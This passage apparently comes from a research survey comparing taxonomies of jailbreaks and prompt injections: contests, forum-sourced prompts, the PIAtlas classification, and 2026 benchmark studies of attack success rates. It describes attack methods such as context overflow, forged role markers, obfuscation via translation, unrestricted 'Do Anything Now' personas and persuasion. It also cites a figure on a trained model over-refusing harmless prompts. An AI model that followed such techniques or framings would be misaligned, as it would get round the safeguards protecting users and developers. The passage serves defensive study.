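HackAPrompt's organisers chose a fixed phrase, "I have been PWNED", so that software could check for success and nobody had to generate harmful text. This avoided the disagreements between judges that made Rao and colleagues' results hard to interpret. But because safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse to say that phrase, HackAPrompt mostly tested prompt injection, not jailbreaking.

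Schulhoff and colleagues argue that someone who can make a model say an arbitrary phrase may also be able to make it produce toxic text. That doesn't follow for a safety-trained model, which might abandon a translation task to say the phrase but still refuse to write hate speech. The argument is stronger for models with tools, because triggering a harmful command often requires making the model output an exact string. The contest also tested one kind of misuse directly by asking some competitors to extract a secret from the developer's prompt. It didn't study three other goals the paper lists: recovering training data, wasting a developer's tokens, and making a service unavailable to others.

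The rules influenced which techniques competitors invented. ChatGPT often added a full stop or a few more words after the required phrase, which made the attempt fail. One team responded with "context overflow", which fills so much of the model's context window that only a very short answer fits. Schulhoff and colleagues present this as a new technique, and it led to a jump in scores. But a criminal who wants a scam email wouldn't mind an extra full stop and would usually want a longer answer. Another challenge put a backslash before every character, which made English hard for the model to read, so competitors switched to Chinese, where one character can be a whole word. The popularity of such techniques in the data is weak evidence of how often criminals would use them.

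The contest gives better evidence about defences. The organisers had written the developers' prompts using the best practices of the time and believed they were robust. Competitors got past nine of the ten prompts in days, which supports the paper's conclusion that instructions in a prompt don't reliably stop injections.

### Jailbreaks from forums and chat logs

People who share jailbreaks online choose their own goals rather than competing for points. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from users' tags.

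The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by how similar their text was. They scored each pair's similarity using the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs that scored above 0.5, then used an algorithm to find sets of prompts with many links among themselves. This produced 131 "communities", about 91% of which contained fewer than nine prompts. The researchers read and named the 11 largest.

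These communities resemble families of copied prompts more than distinct techniques, because someone who rewrites a popular jailbreak in new words could start a new community without changing how the attack works. The names are also based on different criteria. "Toxic" refers to the output, "Virtualization" to a technique, and "Basic" to the original "Do Anything Now" prompt, which gives the model an unrestricted persona, and its close variants. Comparing spelling is still a good way to trace how a prompt spreads. The first "Basic" prompt appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached Discord and other parts of Reddit about a month later.

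Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreaks from similar sources but grouped them by reading them. Three researchers each drafted a set of categories and then agreed on a common one. Two people used it to label the prompts and reached a kappa of 0.87, so they applied the categories consistently. There are five categories, which contain ten narrower patterns:

| Category | What the prompt does | Prompts | Success rate |
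|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised intent | Claims a harmless purpose | 10 | 21% |
| Role play | Assigns a character or an imagined scene | 141 | 24% |
| Structured response | Dictates the form of the answer | 42 | 20% |
| Virtual AI simulation | Has the model imitate a less restricted AI | 218 | 27% |
| Hybrid | Combines several strategies | 37 | 29% |

The success rates come from testing 161 harmful questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and people labelled the answers. Any answer that wasn't a refusal counted as a success, even if it contained no useful information. The differences between the categories are small, and one category has only ten prompts, so the table is weak evidence about which strategy works best. The hybrid category also doesn't show which strategies each of its prompts combined.

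*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) instead used logs of ordinary chatbot conversations, in which nobody had asked the users to attack anything. The researchers took prompts from conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept those that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, which left about 16,850. They read around 200 of them and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set for these tactics and for new ones, and defined each new one. Software merged tactics with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters. The new tactics included putting a content warning before harmful material and presenting harmful material as humour.

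| Collection | Attacks | Basis for grouping | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulhoff and colleagues | Over 600,000 prompts | Earlier papers, plus techniques seen in the contest | 29 techniques |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,405 prompts | Similar spelling | 131 communities, 11 of them named |
| Yu and colleagues | 448 prompts | Researchers' reading | 5 categories, 10 patterns |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | About 16,850 prompts | Similar definitions of tactics | 5,688 clusters |

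The number of classes depends on how each taxonomy was made, so it doesn't measure how varied the attacks were. Yu and colleagues wanted categories that people could apply by hand, so they needed a short list. The number of clusters, 5,688, depends on how similar two definitions had to be for the software to merge them, and a looser threshold would have produced fewer.

### Whether new attacks reuse known elements

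If attackers mostly recombine known elements, a taxonomy of those elements could describe most future attacks. Testers couldn't try every combination, since even 29 techniques make 406 pairs and 3,654 sets of three. But developers could train a model on the elements and hope it would also resist new combinations.

The chat logs show that people combine tactics, with GPT-4 finding an average of 6.3 in each prompt. The logs don't show that the supply of new tactics is running out. One log yielded 2,526 clusters of tactics and the other 3,903, but the combined total was 5,688, so only about 740 appeared in both. Either the list was far from complete, or the software had split similar tactics into separate clusters. A proper test would fix a list of tactics at some date and count how many later attacks need a tactic that isn't on it.

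Yu and colleagues came closer to such a test when they asked 92 people to get a fake news story out of ChatGPT. Half rated themselves as novices at jailbreaking. Most of the self-rated experts imitated existing jailbreaks, while the novices' prompts were more varied, possibly because the novices had seen fewer examples. Some novices used a pattern missing from the taxonomy, in which the request supposedly protects someone from harm, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer. The new pattern fit the researchers' "disguised intent" category, so this small test exposed a gap in their list of ten patterns but not in their five broad categories.

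Training results give some indirect evidence about defence. The WildTeaming researchers had language models combine the tactics into new attacks, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200,000 examples that included these attacks, plain harmful requests and harmless prompts. Adding this safety data cut the model's failure rate from 71% to 1.7% on a separate set of attacks made by the same method, and from 66% to 14% on "Do Anything Now" prompts. The protection carried over to prompts from another source, though less completely. But those prompts were already popular, and users may have pasted them into the chatbot conversations that the tactics came from, so they don't show how the model would handle a new kind of attack.

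### *Guarding the Guardrails*

Even an incomplete taxonomy might help a detector recognise attacks. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) tested this with conversations from a student exercise. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included eliciting bias, obtaining harmful information and revealing a hidden word. The students succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations, which were mostly in Italian and had about three attack prompts each.

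The researchers built their taxonomy from earlier ones and refined it with what they saw in the exercise. It has seven families on three levels. For example, the impersonation and fiction family includes "benign context framing", which sets a request in a harmless-seeming situation, and this in turn includes presenting the request as a game. The labels are multi-label, so one conversation can appear in several rows:

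| Family | Conversations | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

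"Data poisoning" here means planting misleading material in the conversation or making requests gradually more harmful, rather than its usual meaning of corrupting a model's training data. Yu and colleagues had briefly tried gradual escalation on ChatGPT and found it less effective, so its success may depend on the model. The ranking is also uncertain because attempts to get round an arbitrary restriction succeeded 48% of the time, which would raise the success rate of any family that students happened to use often on that task.

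For the detection test, Giarrusso and colleagues showed GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 60 of the attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78%) with it. It recognised 13 only with the taxonomy and two only without it. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

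The test included no harmless conversations, though, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A detector that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have made GPT-5 better at recognising attacks, or just more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using the same exercise that supplied the test conversations, so it may fit those conversations better than it would fit others.

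False alarms can be a serious problem, although Giarrusso and colleagues regard them as less serious than missed attacks because a false alarm only blocks a harmless prompt. In the WildTeaming experiments, a model trained only on harmful examples refused 54% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for a model also trained on harmless ones.

GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. Giving it the taxonomy raised its average recall, the share of the correct labels that it found, from 0.22 to 0.26 for the seven families and from 0.14 to 0.20 on the second level. Part of that gain may come from vocabulary, because without the taxonomy GPT-5 used its own names, which the researchers had to match to theirs. A developer couldn't rely on labels this incomplete to choose a defence according to the type of attack.

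### Attacks that the collections miss

Attackers have reasons to keep good jailbreaks private. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Prompts in the "Anarchy" community took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Yu and colleagues left out prompts with negative votes, assuming they worked badly.

A prompt's popularity is a poor guide to how well it works. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 largest communities succeeded 69% of the time, and a sample of 129 prompts from smaller communities succeeded 64% of the time. Both averages include questions that the model often answered without any jailbreak. For questions about illegal activity, the large communities' prompts raised the share answered from 5% to 52%. Chat logs avoid the bias towards published prompts, but the WildTeaming collection includes only conversations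 in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt or the answer, so it lacks attacks disguised well enough to escape the tool.

Contest rules and forum habits also favour prompts of different lengths. HackAPrompt deducted points for length, whereas the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts. It isn't clear that the extra length helps. Yu and colleagues found a weak correlation between length and success (0.21), and Shen and colleagues found a similar one (0.16) that could easily be due to chance. But a taxonomy based only on the contest would probably underrepresent the long, elaborate role-play prompts that were common online.

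These collections may contain few techniques that depend on languages other than English, because the forums were largely English-speaking and HackAPrompt's developer prompts were mostly in English. The Italian exercise helps fill this gap, but its results can't separate the effect of language from that of the model. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families, perhaps because a 7-billion-parameter model often can't read disguised text. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had the same problem with Base64.

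Vendors also change their models in response to published attacks. When Schulhoff and colleagues reran successful ChatGPT prompts on a newer version of ChatGPT, many failed. Shen and colleagues measured a larger drop after an update in November 2023, when the average success rate of the major communities' prompts on GPT-3.5 fell from 69% to 10%. The model still answered about as many of the same questions as before when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak. It also refused to add 1 and 1 if the question came with one of the old jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI had set up its system to recognise the prompts themselves. Small changes in wording raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 48% to as much as 86%. A technique may therefore still work after a vendor has blocked its best-known examples.

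## The PIAtlas classification of how injected instructions are built

Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections, in October 2026. They derived its six classes from an account of how a model comes to follow an instruction, rather than by collecting attacks and grouping similar ones. They then labelled several thousand attacks to measure how common each class is. Known attacks also guided the choice of classes, so the labelled data aren't a fully independent test of them.

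### Construction as the only axis

PIAtlas classifies injected text by how it is built. The classification leaves out the attacker's goal, the method used to search for wording, and delivery, which includes the channel, the medium and whether the attack is split across several messages. Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to send a user's meeting notes to an outside address. The request's class doesn't depend on whether the attacker plants it in an email or a web page, or on whether they write it by hand or use software to search for wording that works.

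One advantage is that a new channel doesn't require a new class. An instruction planted in an agent's long-term memory gets the same label as it would in an email.

A disadvantage of PIAtlas is that it doesn't cover delivery, which is sometimes the most important part of an attack. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 incidents that security researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. None used more than three classes, and some used only a plain instruction, hidden where the model would read it but people wouldn't notice it. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant retrieved the attacker's email without the victim clicking on anything, and the stolen data left through an image link. PIAtlas describes the wording of that email but not the retrieval or the image link, and a developer could have stopped the attack at either step.

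### Six decisions and six classes

Damianakis and Psounis derive the classes by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text could make the model comply. They describe the model as making six decisions before it acts. Each depends on a different part of the text, which the attacker can change without changing the request.

| Decision | Class | Model property involved | Defence said to counter it |
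|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | Obfuscation | The model can read encoded, translated and reworded text that filters and safety training rarely cover | Decoding text before checking it, and filtering improbable strings |
| Attributing it to a source | Structural spoofing | Training teaches the model to trust the format of a conversation, such as its role markers | Marking or separating untrusted text |
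| Recognising an instruction and ranking it against others | Instruction manipulation | The model follows instructions and separates them poorly from data | Training it to rank instructions by source, and detecting when it departs from its task |
| Weighing the reasons to comply | Social engineering | The model is trained to be helpful and has learned from human text to respond to social pressure | Training against persuasion, and verifying authority outside the prompt |
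| Judging the request in its situation | Scenario framing | The model can play roles, and its safe behaviour is tied to its usual role as an assistant | Training it to behave the same way in any scenario, and limiting personas |
| Choosing the form of the response | Output coercion | The model has learned to produce set formats and tends to continue an answer once it has begun | Checking the output, and limiting users' control over how it begins |

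Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the six decisions are a simplified description of behaviour, and they ran no experiment to test whether a model makes each decision separately. They point out that OpenAI's Model Spec addresses all of the decisions except reading the text. But the Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave, which is weak evidence of how they actually work.

They didn't test the defences in the table either, and some defences may work against several classes. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to attack a simulated email assistant. Text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks, partly because many looked like ordinary business email. A language model prompted to look for injections caught 99.4%, although nobody had designed it for a particular class.

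### Rules for telling the classes apart

Labels apply to pieces of text rather than whole attacks. Each piece is the shortest stretch that changes one of the six parts, so an attack with several pieces can belong to several classes. A piece normally belongs to only one class, but obfuscation can overlap with other classes because a disguised sentence may also be, for instance, a claim of authority.

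Labellers test for the classes in a fixed order. They begin with obfuscation, since they have to decode hidden text before they can judge what it does. They then test for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing and social engineering, and finish with instruction manipulation. Further rules separate classes that are easy to confuse:

- A claim of authority is structural spoofing if the text imitates the format of a trusted message, but social engineering if the claim is in ordinary prose.
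- Giving the model a persona is scenario framing, but a person who claims to have a certain job is using social engineering.
- Arguing that the model shouldn't refuse is social engineering, while simply forbidding a refusal is output coercion.
- Inventing something the assistant has already said is structural spoofing, while dictating what it says next is output coercion.
- A real-world purpose for the request is social engineering, but a fictional world is scenario framing.

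Labellers can apply these rules using the text alone, without guessing what the attacker intended. Rao and colleagues' three intents required such guesses, and more than one intent can apply to a single output.

The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms. A technique must be visible in the text and affect the model that follows the instruction, not just a human reader or a filter. Telling the assistant to hide its action from the user doesn't count as a technique, because it is part of what the attacker wants the assistant to do.

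Unlike the other classes, instruction manipulation includes the plain command. Any injection that meets none of the other classes' tests goes there. The class resembles pragmatics in Rao and colleagues' scheme, which can include almost any attack that doesn't fit elsewhere. Damianakis and Psounis report that none of the categories in 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class, but that result is less impressive when one of the six classes is this broad.

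### Conditions for adding or merging a class

Damianakis and Psounis call the number six a "heuristic approximation" and say what would change it. A new class has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It works by changing a part of the text that no existing class covers.
- It can't become a technique of an existing class without changing how it works.
- It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
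- It has a defence aimed at it that differs from the defences for the existing classes.

They would merge two classes if models turned out to read both parts of the text in one decision, or if every technique in one class could move to the other and still work the same way.

These conditions let critics say what evidence would count against the scheme. The fourth condition for a new class is odd, though, because a newly discovered kind of attack with no specific defence would have to go under an existing class until someone developed a defence.

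Some evidence already supports moving the boundary PIAtlas draws between a forged role marker (structural spoofing) and a prose claim to be the user (social engineering). Ye and colleagues, who found that models infer who is speaking from style, tested whether models treat the two differently. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise each role marker's effect on a model's internal signals. They put the same web text inside every marker, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

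They then gave four open models text that real users had written, but labelled it as tool output. The probes still assigned an average probability of 76% to 88% that it came from a user. Stating in plain prose that a command came from the user also moved the model's internal signals towards those for real user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the injection succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly.

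This suggests that a forged marker and a prose claim about the speaker can affect the same decision. It doesn't justify merging the two classes, because social engineering also includes urgency, flattery and other pressure that Ye and colleagues didn't test. Moving only claims about who is speaking into structural spoofing would fit their results better. The experiment covered models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the signals more clearly.

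### The corpus and its labels

To measure how common the classes are, Damianakis and Psounis combined twenty public datasets into a collection called PICorpus. The datasets contained 868,374 records, almost half of them exact duplicates. Removing the duplicates shrank one family of datasets from 321,888 rows to 4,190 and left 444,498 distinct instructions overall. About 94% of these came from contests and online games. Many were failed attempts, and some weren't attacks.

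They labelled 8,663 templates, which are attack texts with the specific request replaced by a placeholder where possible. This partly prevents a benchmark from dominating the results by repeating one attack with many requests. The labelled set has two parts:

- all 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks, which the paper calls the curated partition
- a random sample of 4,000 templates from the first phase of LLMail-Inject, which represents attackers who could adapt to defences

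Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels. It read each template separately, chose every technique that applied, and quoted the words that justified each choice. The paper's first author then labelled 300 templates without seeing Claude's labels or the templates' sources.

The paper measures their agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of Claude's labels that the author also assigned, and recall is the share of the author's labels that Claude found. The score is

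F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Claude assigned 800 class labels and the author assigned 776. The published agreement figures imply that 767 matched, which gives a precision of 0.96 (767/800), a recall of 0.99 (767/776), and an F1 of 0.97. Leaving out instruction manipulation, which appears in nearly every template and is easy to agree on, lowers the F1 only to about 0.96.

The F1 for techniques was 0.92, close to the result for classes, but Claude and the author chose exactly the same set of techniques for only 56% of the templates, compared with 87% for classes. The class-level results are therefore more reliable than the count of any particular technique.

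The main weakness is that the only human labeller had helped design the taxonomy. The score shows that Claude applied the written rules much as someone who helped write them did, but a person who knew only the rules might interpret them differently.

For another taxonomy, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, did have two people label the same 115 attacks, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70. This result isn't directly comparable with the PIAtlas one, since the labellers had to choose among hundreds of narrow categories, but it does measure whether different people reach the same answer.

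Using one model as the labeller adds another uncertainty. Two runs of Claude on 64 templates agreed almost perfectly (F1 of 0.99 for classes), but a model can make the same mistake in both runs. When Iyer and colleagues had a model from another company reclassify 200 attacks, it agreed with the first model on the attacker's target 94.5% of the time, but on both target and technique only 80.5% of the time. Damianakis and Psounis haven't run a similar comparison, though they have published every label and the words quoted to support it.

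### How often attacks combine classes

This table shows the share of templates that contain each class. Agent Security Bench (ASB) supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates by combining five sentence patterns with 400 tool names. The middle column shows the approximate shares without ASB, calculated from the published shares.

| Class | All benchmarks | Benchmarks without ASB | LLMail-Inject sample |
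|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |

The median benchmark template combines two classes and three techniques. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attacks usually combine classes, but only a few at a time. Almost every template contains instruction manipulation, so a typical combination pairs it with one other class. About 38% of the templates belong to a single class. Most of these come from ASB, and without it the figure is about 22%, so the finding that attacks usually combine classes doesn't depend on that benchmark.

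Templates in the sample from the LLMail-Inject contest contain an average of 3.3 classes, compared with 1.9 in the benchmarks, and about 77% combine three or more. The conclusion that attackers use only a few classes at a time therefore fits the benchmarks better than people trying to get past defences.

Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether software could find similar constructions without being given the classes. They used an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They instructed it to represent each text's rhetorical strategy rather than its topic, then grouped texts whose numbers were close. The groups scored 0.51 for agreement with the PIAtlas labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored 0.40.

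Much of the structure seems to come from each benchmark's wording. When the researchers divided the templates into ten groups, pairs that used identical techniques but came from different benchmarks ended up together 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. This counts against the paper's larger conjecture that attacks built in the same way occupy their own region, which testers could explore systematically. The researchers suggest searching for new attacks class by class, but they haven't compared this with a search that ignores the classes.

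### Benchmarks and adaptive attackers

Developers often test defences for agents on ASB, InjecAgent, AgentDojo or AgentDyn. PIAtlas finds two classes each in ASB and InjecAgent, and four each in AgentDojo and AgentDyn. None of these benchmarks contains scenario framing. PIAtlas counts a class as covered if it appears in at least 5% of a benchmark's templates, which is a low threshold. AgentDojo has only 36 templates, and three of them account for its coverage of obfuscation. A good score on one of these benchmarks provides little evidence of how a defence performs against the classes missing from that benchmark.

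Iyer and colleagues looked for gaps differently, by arranging attacks in a grid of four targets and six techniques. They found that three major benchmarks covered at most six of the 24 cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo covered the same two cells, because the grid treats any attack through outside data as one technique. PIAtlas ignores how the text arrives, so it can miss gaps that the grid reveals. But it also shows that AgentDojo covers two more classes than InjecAgent, a difference that doesn't appear in the grid.

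The contest attacks differ from the benchmark attacks most clearly in how often they use obfuscation and structural spoofing. After using the human labels to correct for Claude's errors, Damianakis and Psounis estimate that obfuscation was 59 percentage points more common in the contest and structural spoofing 42 points more common. They also report a 32-point gap for social engineering, but much of that comes from ASB. In the uncorrected figures, leaving out ASB reduces the gap from 37 points to about 15.

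Damianakis and Psounis interpret the difference as evidence that attackers favour these classes when they face a defence. That is plausible for obfuscation, which is meant to get past inspection. But they have no comparison group of similar attackers working without defences, so they can't separate the effect of the defences from other features of the contest. Their comparison also combines results from several defences and two target models. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, one model was vulnerable to direct instructions, while attackers targeting the other had to make the injection look relevant to the assistant's task.

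The rules probably affected the results too. The highest-ranked teams often imitated role markers, and PIAtlas labels only entries from the first phase. In the second phase, the organisers removed such markers from the emails before the model read them, so structural spoofing might have been less common. How often attackers used a technique also doesn't show how well it worked, since only about 1.4% of the distinct LLMail-Inject entries in PICorpus achieved their objective.

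Separate evidence also shows that fixed benchmarks can make a defence look too strong. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the model with attacks from their contest, 32% succeeded. The way the attacks were built may explain part of the increase, but so may the email setting or the number of people who refined the attacks.

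Labelling the attempts from another contest with PIAtlas could help show whether obfuscation and structural spoofing are as common outside email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, including coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most researchers would need the organisers' cooperation to label the attempts, because the organisers have publicly released only 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks. They share the full data with government institutes in the UK and US.

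### Other languages and jailbreaks

The datasets are mostly in English, and many of those with indirect injections involve email assistants. Switching to another language counts as obfuscation when an attacker does it to disguise an instruction, but not when, for example, a user who normally writes in Italian makes a request in Italian. PIAtlas's tests of its labels provide little evidence of how well labellers would make this distinction in multilingual applications.

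PIAtlas also leaves out collections of pure jailbreaks, but it keeps techniques from jailbreak research, such as personas and bans on refusing, when they appear in injections. Its classes could therefore describe many jailbreaks, but the percentages in the table don't show how common they are among jailbreaks. Scenario framing appears in only 14% of the benchmark templates and 4% of the contest sample, while about 80% of the jailbreaks in Yu and colleagues' collection were in the categories for role play and imitating a less restricted AI.

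A few pure jailbreaks got into the labelled data because Damianakis and Psounis excluded them by whole dataset rather than by individual text. Agent-SafetyBench appears to cover all six classes only because 20 of its 24 templates are jailbreaks aimed at safety training. The other four contain only instruction manipulation.

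## Reviews of 2026 that tested attack classes under matched conditions

To compare how well classes of attack work, researchers have to run many attacks on the same models, with the same requests and the same judge. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, a paper they later renamed JailbreakRadar. They put 17 attack methods into six classes according to whether a method changes the wording of the harmful request and, if so, how it produces the new wording. In one class, for example, people write the prompts, and in another the attacker trains a language model to write them. They tested the methods on up to eight models with 160 requests.

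Obfuscation was generally the weakest class, but its four methods varied widely, with average ASRs of 12%, 22%, 28% and 62%. The models gave harmful answers to 41% of the requests with no attack, so three of the four methods did worse than asking directly. Translating requests into a language with little training data succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, but only 1% on PaLM 2. Chu and colleagues think the GPT models were vulnerable because they could read the disguised text, which fits Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation.

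The conditions weren't fully matched either. One method got 50 answers per request and counted as successful if any was harmful, while the others got one answer per request.

### Seven types and several metrics

Xu and colleagues sorted 34 attacks into seven types, giving each attack a single label based on its dominant mechanism. They tested 13 of the attacks on ten models, using 200 requests from the public benchmark HarmBench.

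| Type | What the attacker relies on | Attacks listed | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob | The model's probabilities or other internal signals | 9 | 1 |
| Strategy | Persuasion or framing designed by people | 8 | 4 |
| LLM | Another language model that writes and revises prompts | 6 | 2 |
| Multi-round | Several turns of conversation | 5 | 1 |
| Flaw | Weaknesses of particular models, such as in some languages | 3 | 2 |
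| Shuffle | Small changes to the surface of the text | 2 | 2 |
| Template | Variations on complete, ready-made prompts | 1 | 1 |

Giving each attack a single label keeps the types separate but hides overlaps. For instance, ReNeLLM counts as a strategy attack, although it also uses a language model to write its prompts. Three types have only one tested attack each, so their success rates are those of single methods. The four strategy attacks had average success rates from 26% to 67%.

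An average can also hide large differences between models. An attack called LLM-Adaptive had an average ASR of 58%, but it succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. ActorBreaker, a multi-round attack, had a similar average of 61% and succeeded between 25% and 80% of the time on every model. Xu and colleagues measure this difference with a concentration index. If α₁ to α_N are an attack's success rates on N models, and A is their sum, the index is

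(α₁/A)² + (α₂/A)² + … + (α_N/A)².

With ten models, the score is 0.1 if an attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. ActorBreaker scored 0.11 and LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16.

The index is part of the Security Cube framework, which also measures cost, stability, transfer between models and effects on internal signals. Some of these measures separate attacks with similar ASRs. CodeAttacker's average ASR was 55%, close to LLM-Adaptive's, but on a Llama model it used about 900 tokens per request, compared with 444,000 for LLM-Adaptive. GPTFuzzer and PAP, a persuasion attack, had average ASRs of 52% and 49%, but on models other than the one they were written for, GPTFuzzer's prompts succeeded 8% of the time and PAP's 36%.

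Their stability metric is less useful. For each of 12 questions, they generated ten prompts and calculated the standard deviation of the results. Nearly all the published values fit the formula for yes-or-no outcomes with success rate p,

√(p(1 − p)),

which is 0 if an attack always works and also if it always fails. ReNeLLM had the highest average ASR but came out as the least stable attack, at 0.44. DrAttack, with an average ASR of only 26%, got a much better score of 0.12. The metric therefore partly repeats the ASR, and a low value may only mean that the attack seldom works.

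The choice of requests may matter as much as the choice of attack. Xu and colleagues ran the attacks on a new set of requests to check whether newer models had seen HarmBench in training. LLM-Adaptive's success rate on Qwen2.5-Max rose from 0% to 74%, while GPTFuzzer's on DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88.5% to 12%. Some of these figures could be errors, since two tables in the paper give different success rates, 66% and 36%, for the same attack on the same model with the new requests.

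How well a defence worked also depended on the model. A safety reminder in the system message prevented 94% of PAP's successes on a Llama model but only 1% on a Mistral model. The most effective of the five defences, which reads the model's internal signals, prevented at least 96% of successes for 11 of the 13 attacks. It prevented only 32% of ActorBreaker's successes on Mistral and 46% on Llama.

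### Three linked taxonomies

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, handle overlapping attacks differently, by giving each attack every label that applies. They collected 272 studies up to May 2026. GPT-4.1 helped with a preliminary grouping, and the researchers then assigned the labels themselves. They use three taxonomies:

- **Attacks** are divided by black-box or white-box access, and then by method. Black-box methods include changing the prompt, searching for better wording, using another language model, and spreading the attack over several turns.
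- **Defences** either detect an attack or try to prevent its effects. The taxonomy also records where they act, such as on the input, the output or the model's internal signals.
- **Model vulnerabilities** have nine classes, including poor handling of unusual formats, excessive reliance on users' instructions, susceptibility to persuasion, and willingness to play roles.

The taxonomies are linked because an attack gets labels for both its method and the vulnerabilities it exploits. For example, an attack that disguises a request as a coding task counts as obfuscation in the first taxonomy, and the third lists it as exploiting the model's handling of formats and its reliance on instructions. These links could help a developer guess which other attacks a defence might stop, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that labels alone don't establish causes.

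Some labels are too broad to separate attacks well. "Conditional compliance" means that a model gives unsafe output only under certain conditions, which could describe almost any jailbreak. Ten of the 20 attacks tested have this label. Another label, for exploiting flaws in the model's behaviour, applies to 11 of the 16 black-box attacks.

### What a success rate belongs to

Three attacks appear in the tests of all three groups, with quite different average ASRs:

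| Attack | Chu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Hong and colleagues, hosted models | Hong and colleagues, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 62% | 26% | 17% | 20% |
| PAIR | 61% | 50% | 10% | 27% |
| GPTFuzzer | 55% | 52% | 43% | 85% |

The groups used different models, requests, judges and settings, so the table can't show which of these caused the differences in their results. Even on the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DrAttack succeeded 80% of the time in the earliest test and 27% in the next.

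For this reason, Hong and colleagues attach every result to a combination of five things,

⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩,

which stand for the model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. The settings of each part also count, such as how many attempts an attack may make. Two success rates are directly comparable only if everything matches except the part under study.

They tested six hosted models through their developers' or providers' interfaces, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and ran five small open models themselves. The hosted models could be tested only with the 16 black-box attacks and five black-box defences. The open models could be tested with all 20 attacks and nine defences. Counting "no attack" and "no defence" as options gives

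6 × 17 × 6 + 5 × 21 × 10 = 1,662

combinations. With 100 requests for each, the experiment produced 166,200 answers, which the researchers have published.

The 100 requests aren't typical of harmful requests in general. Hong and colleagues started with 300 requests from three benchmarks and measured how often 29 models answered them without an attack. They kept the 50 that the models answered most often, as a harder test for defences, and the 50 answered least often, as a harder test for attacks.

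The researchers released a much larger collection, JailbreakDB, with the paper but didn't use it. It has 445,752 prompts labelled as jailbreaks, from 48 sources, and 1,094,122 harmless ones. Two sources supply 58% of the jailbreaks, so the researchers recommend sampling evenly across sources when testing defences. The prompts labelled as jailbreaks include plain harmful requests. A separate column records whether a prompt uses any technique, but not which one, so comparing classes would require further labelling.

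### When an attack makes answers safer

Because Hong and colleagues ran the same requests with and without attacks, they could count changes in both directions. These are the averages for the 16 black-box attacks with no defence:

| Result | Hosted models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without an attack | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Harmful answers with an attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |
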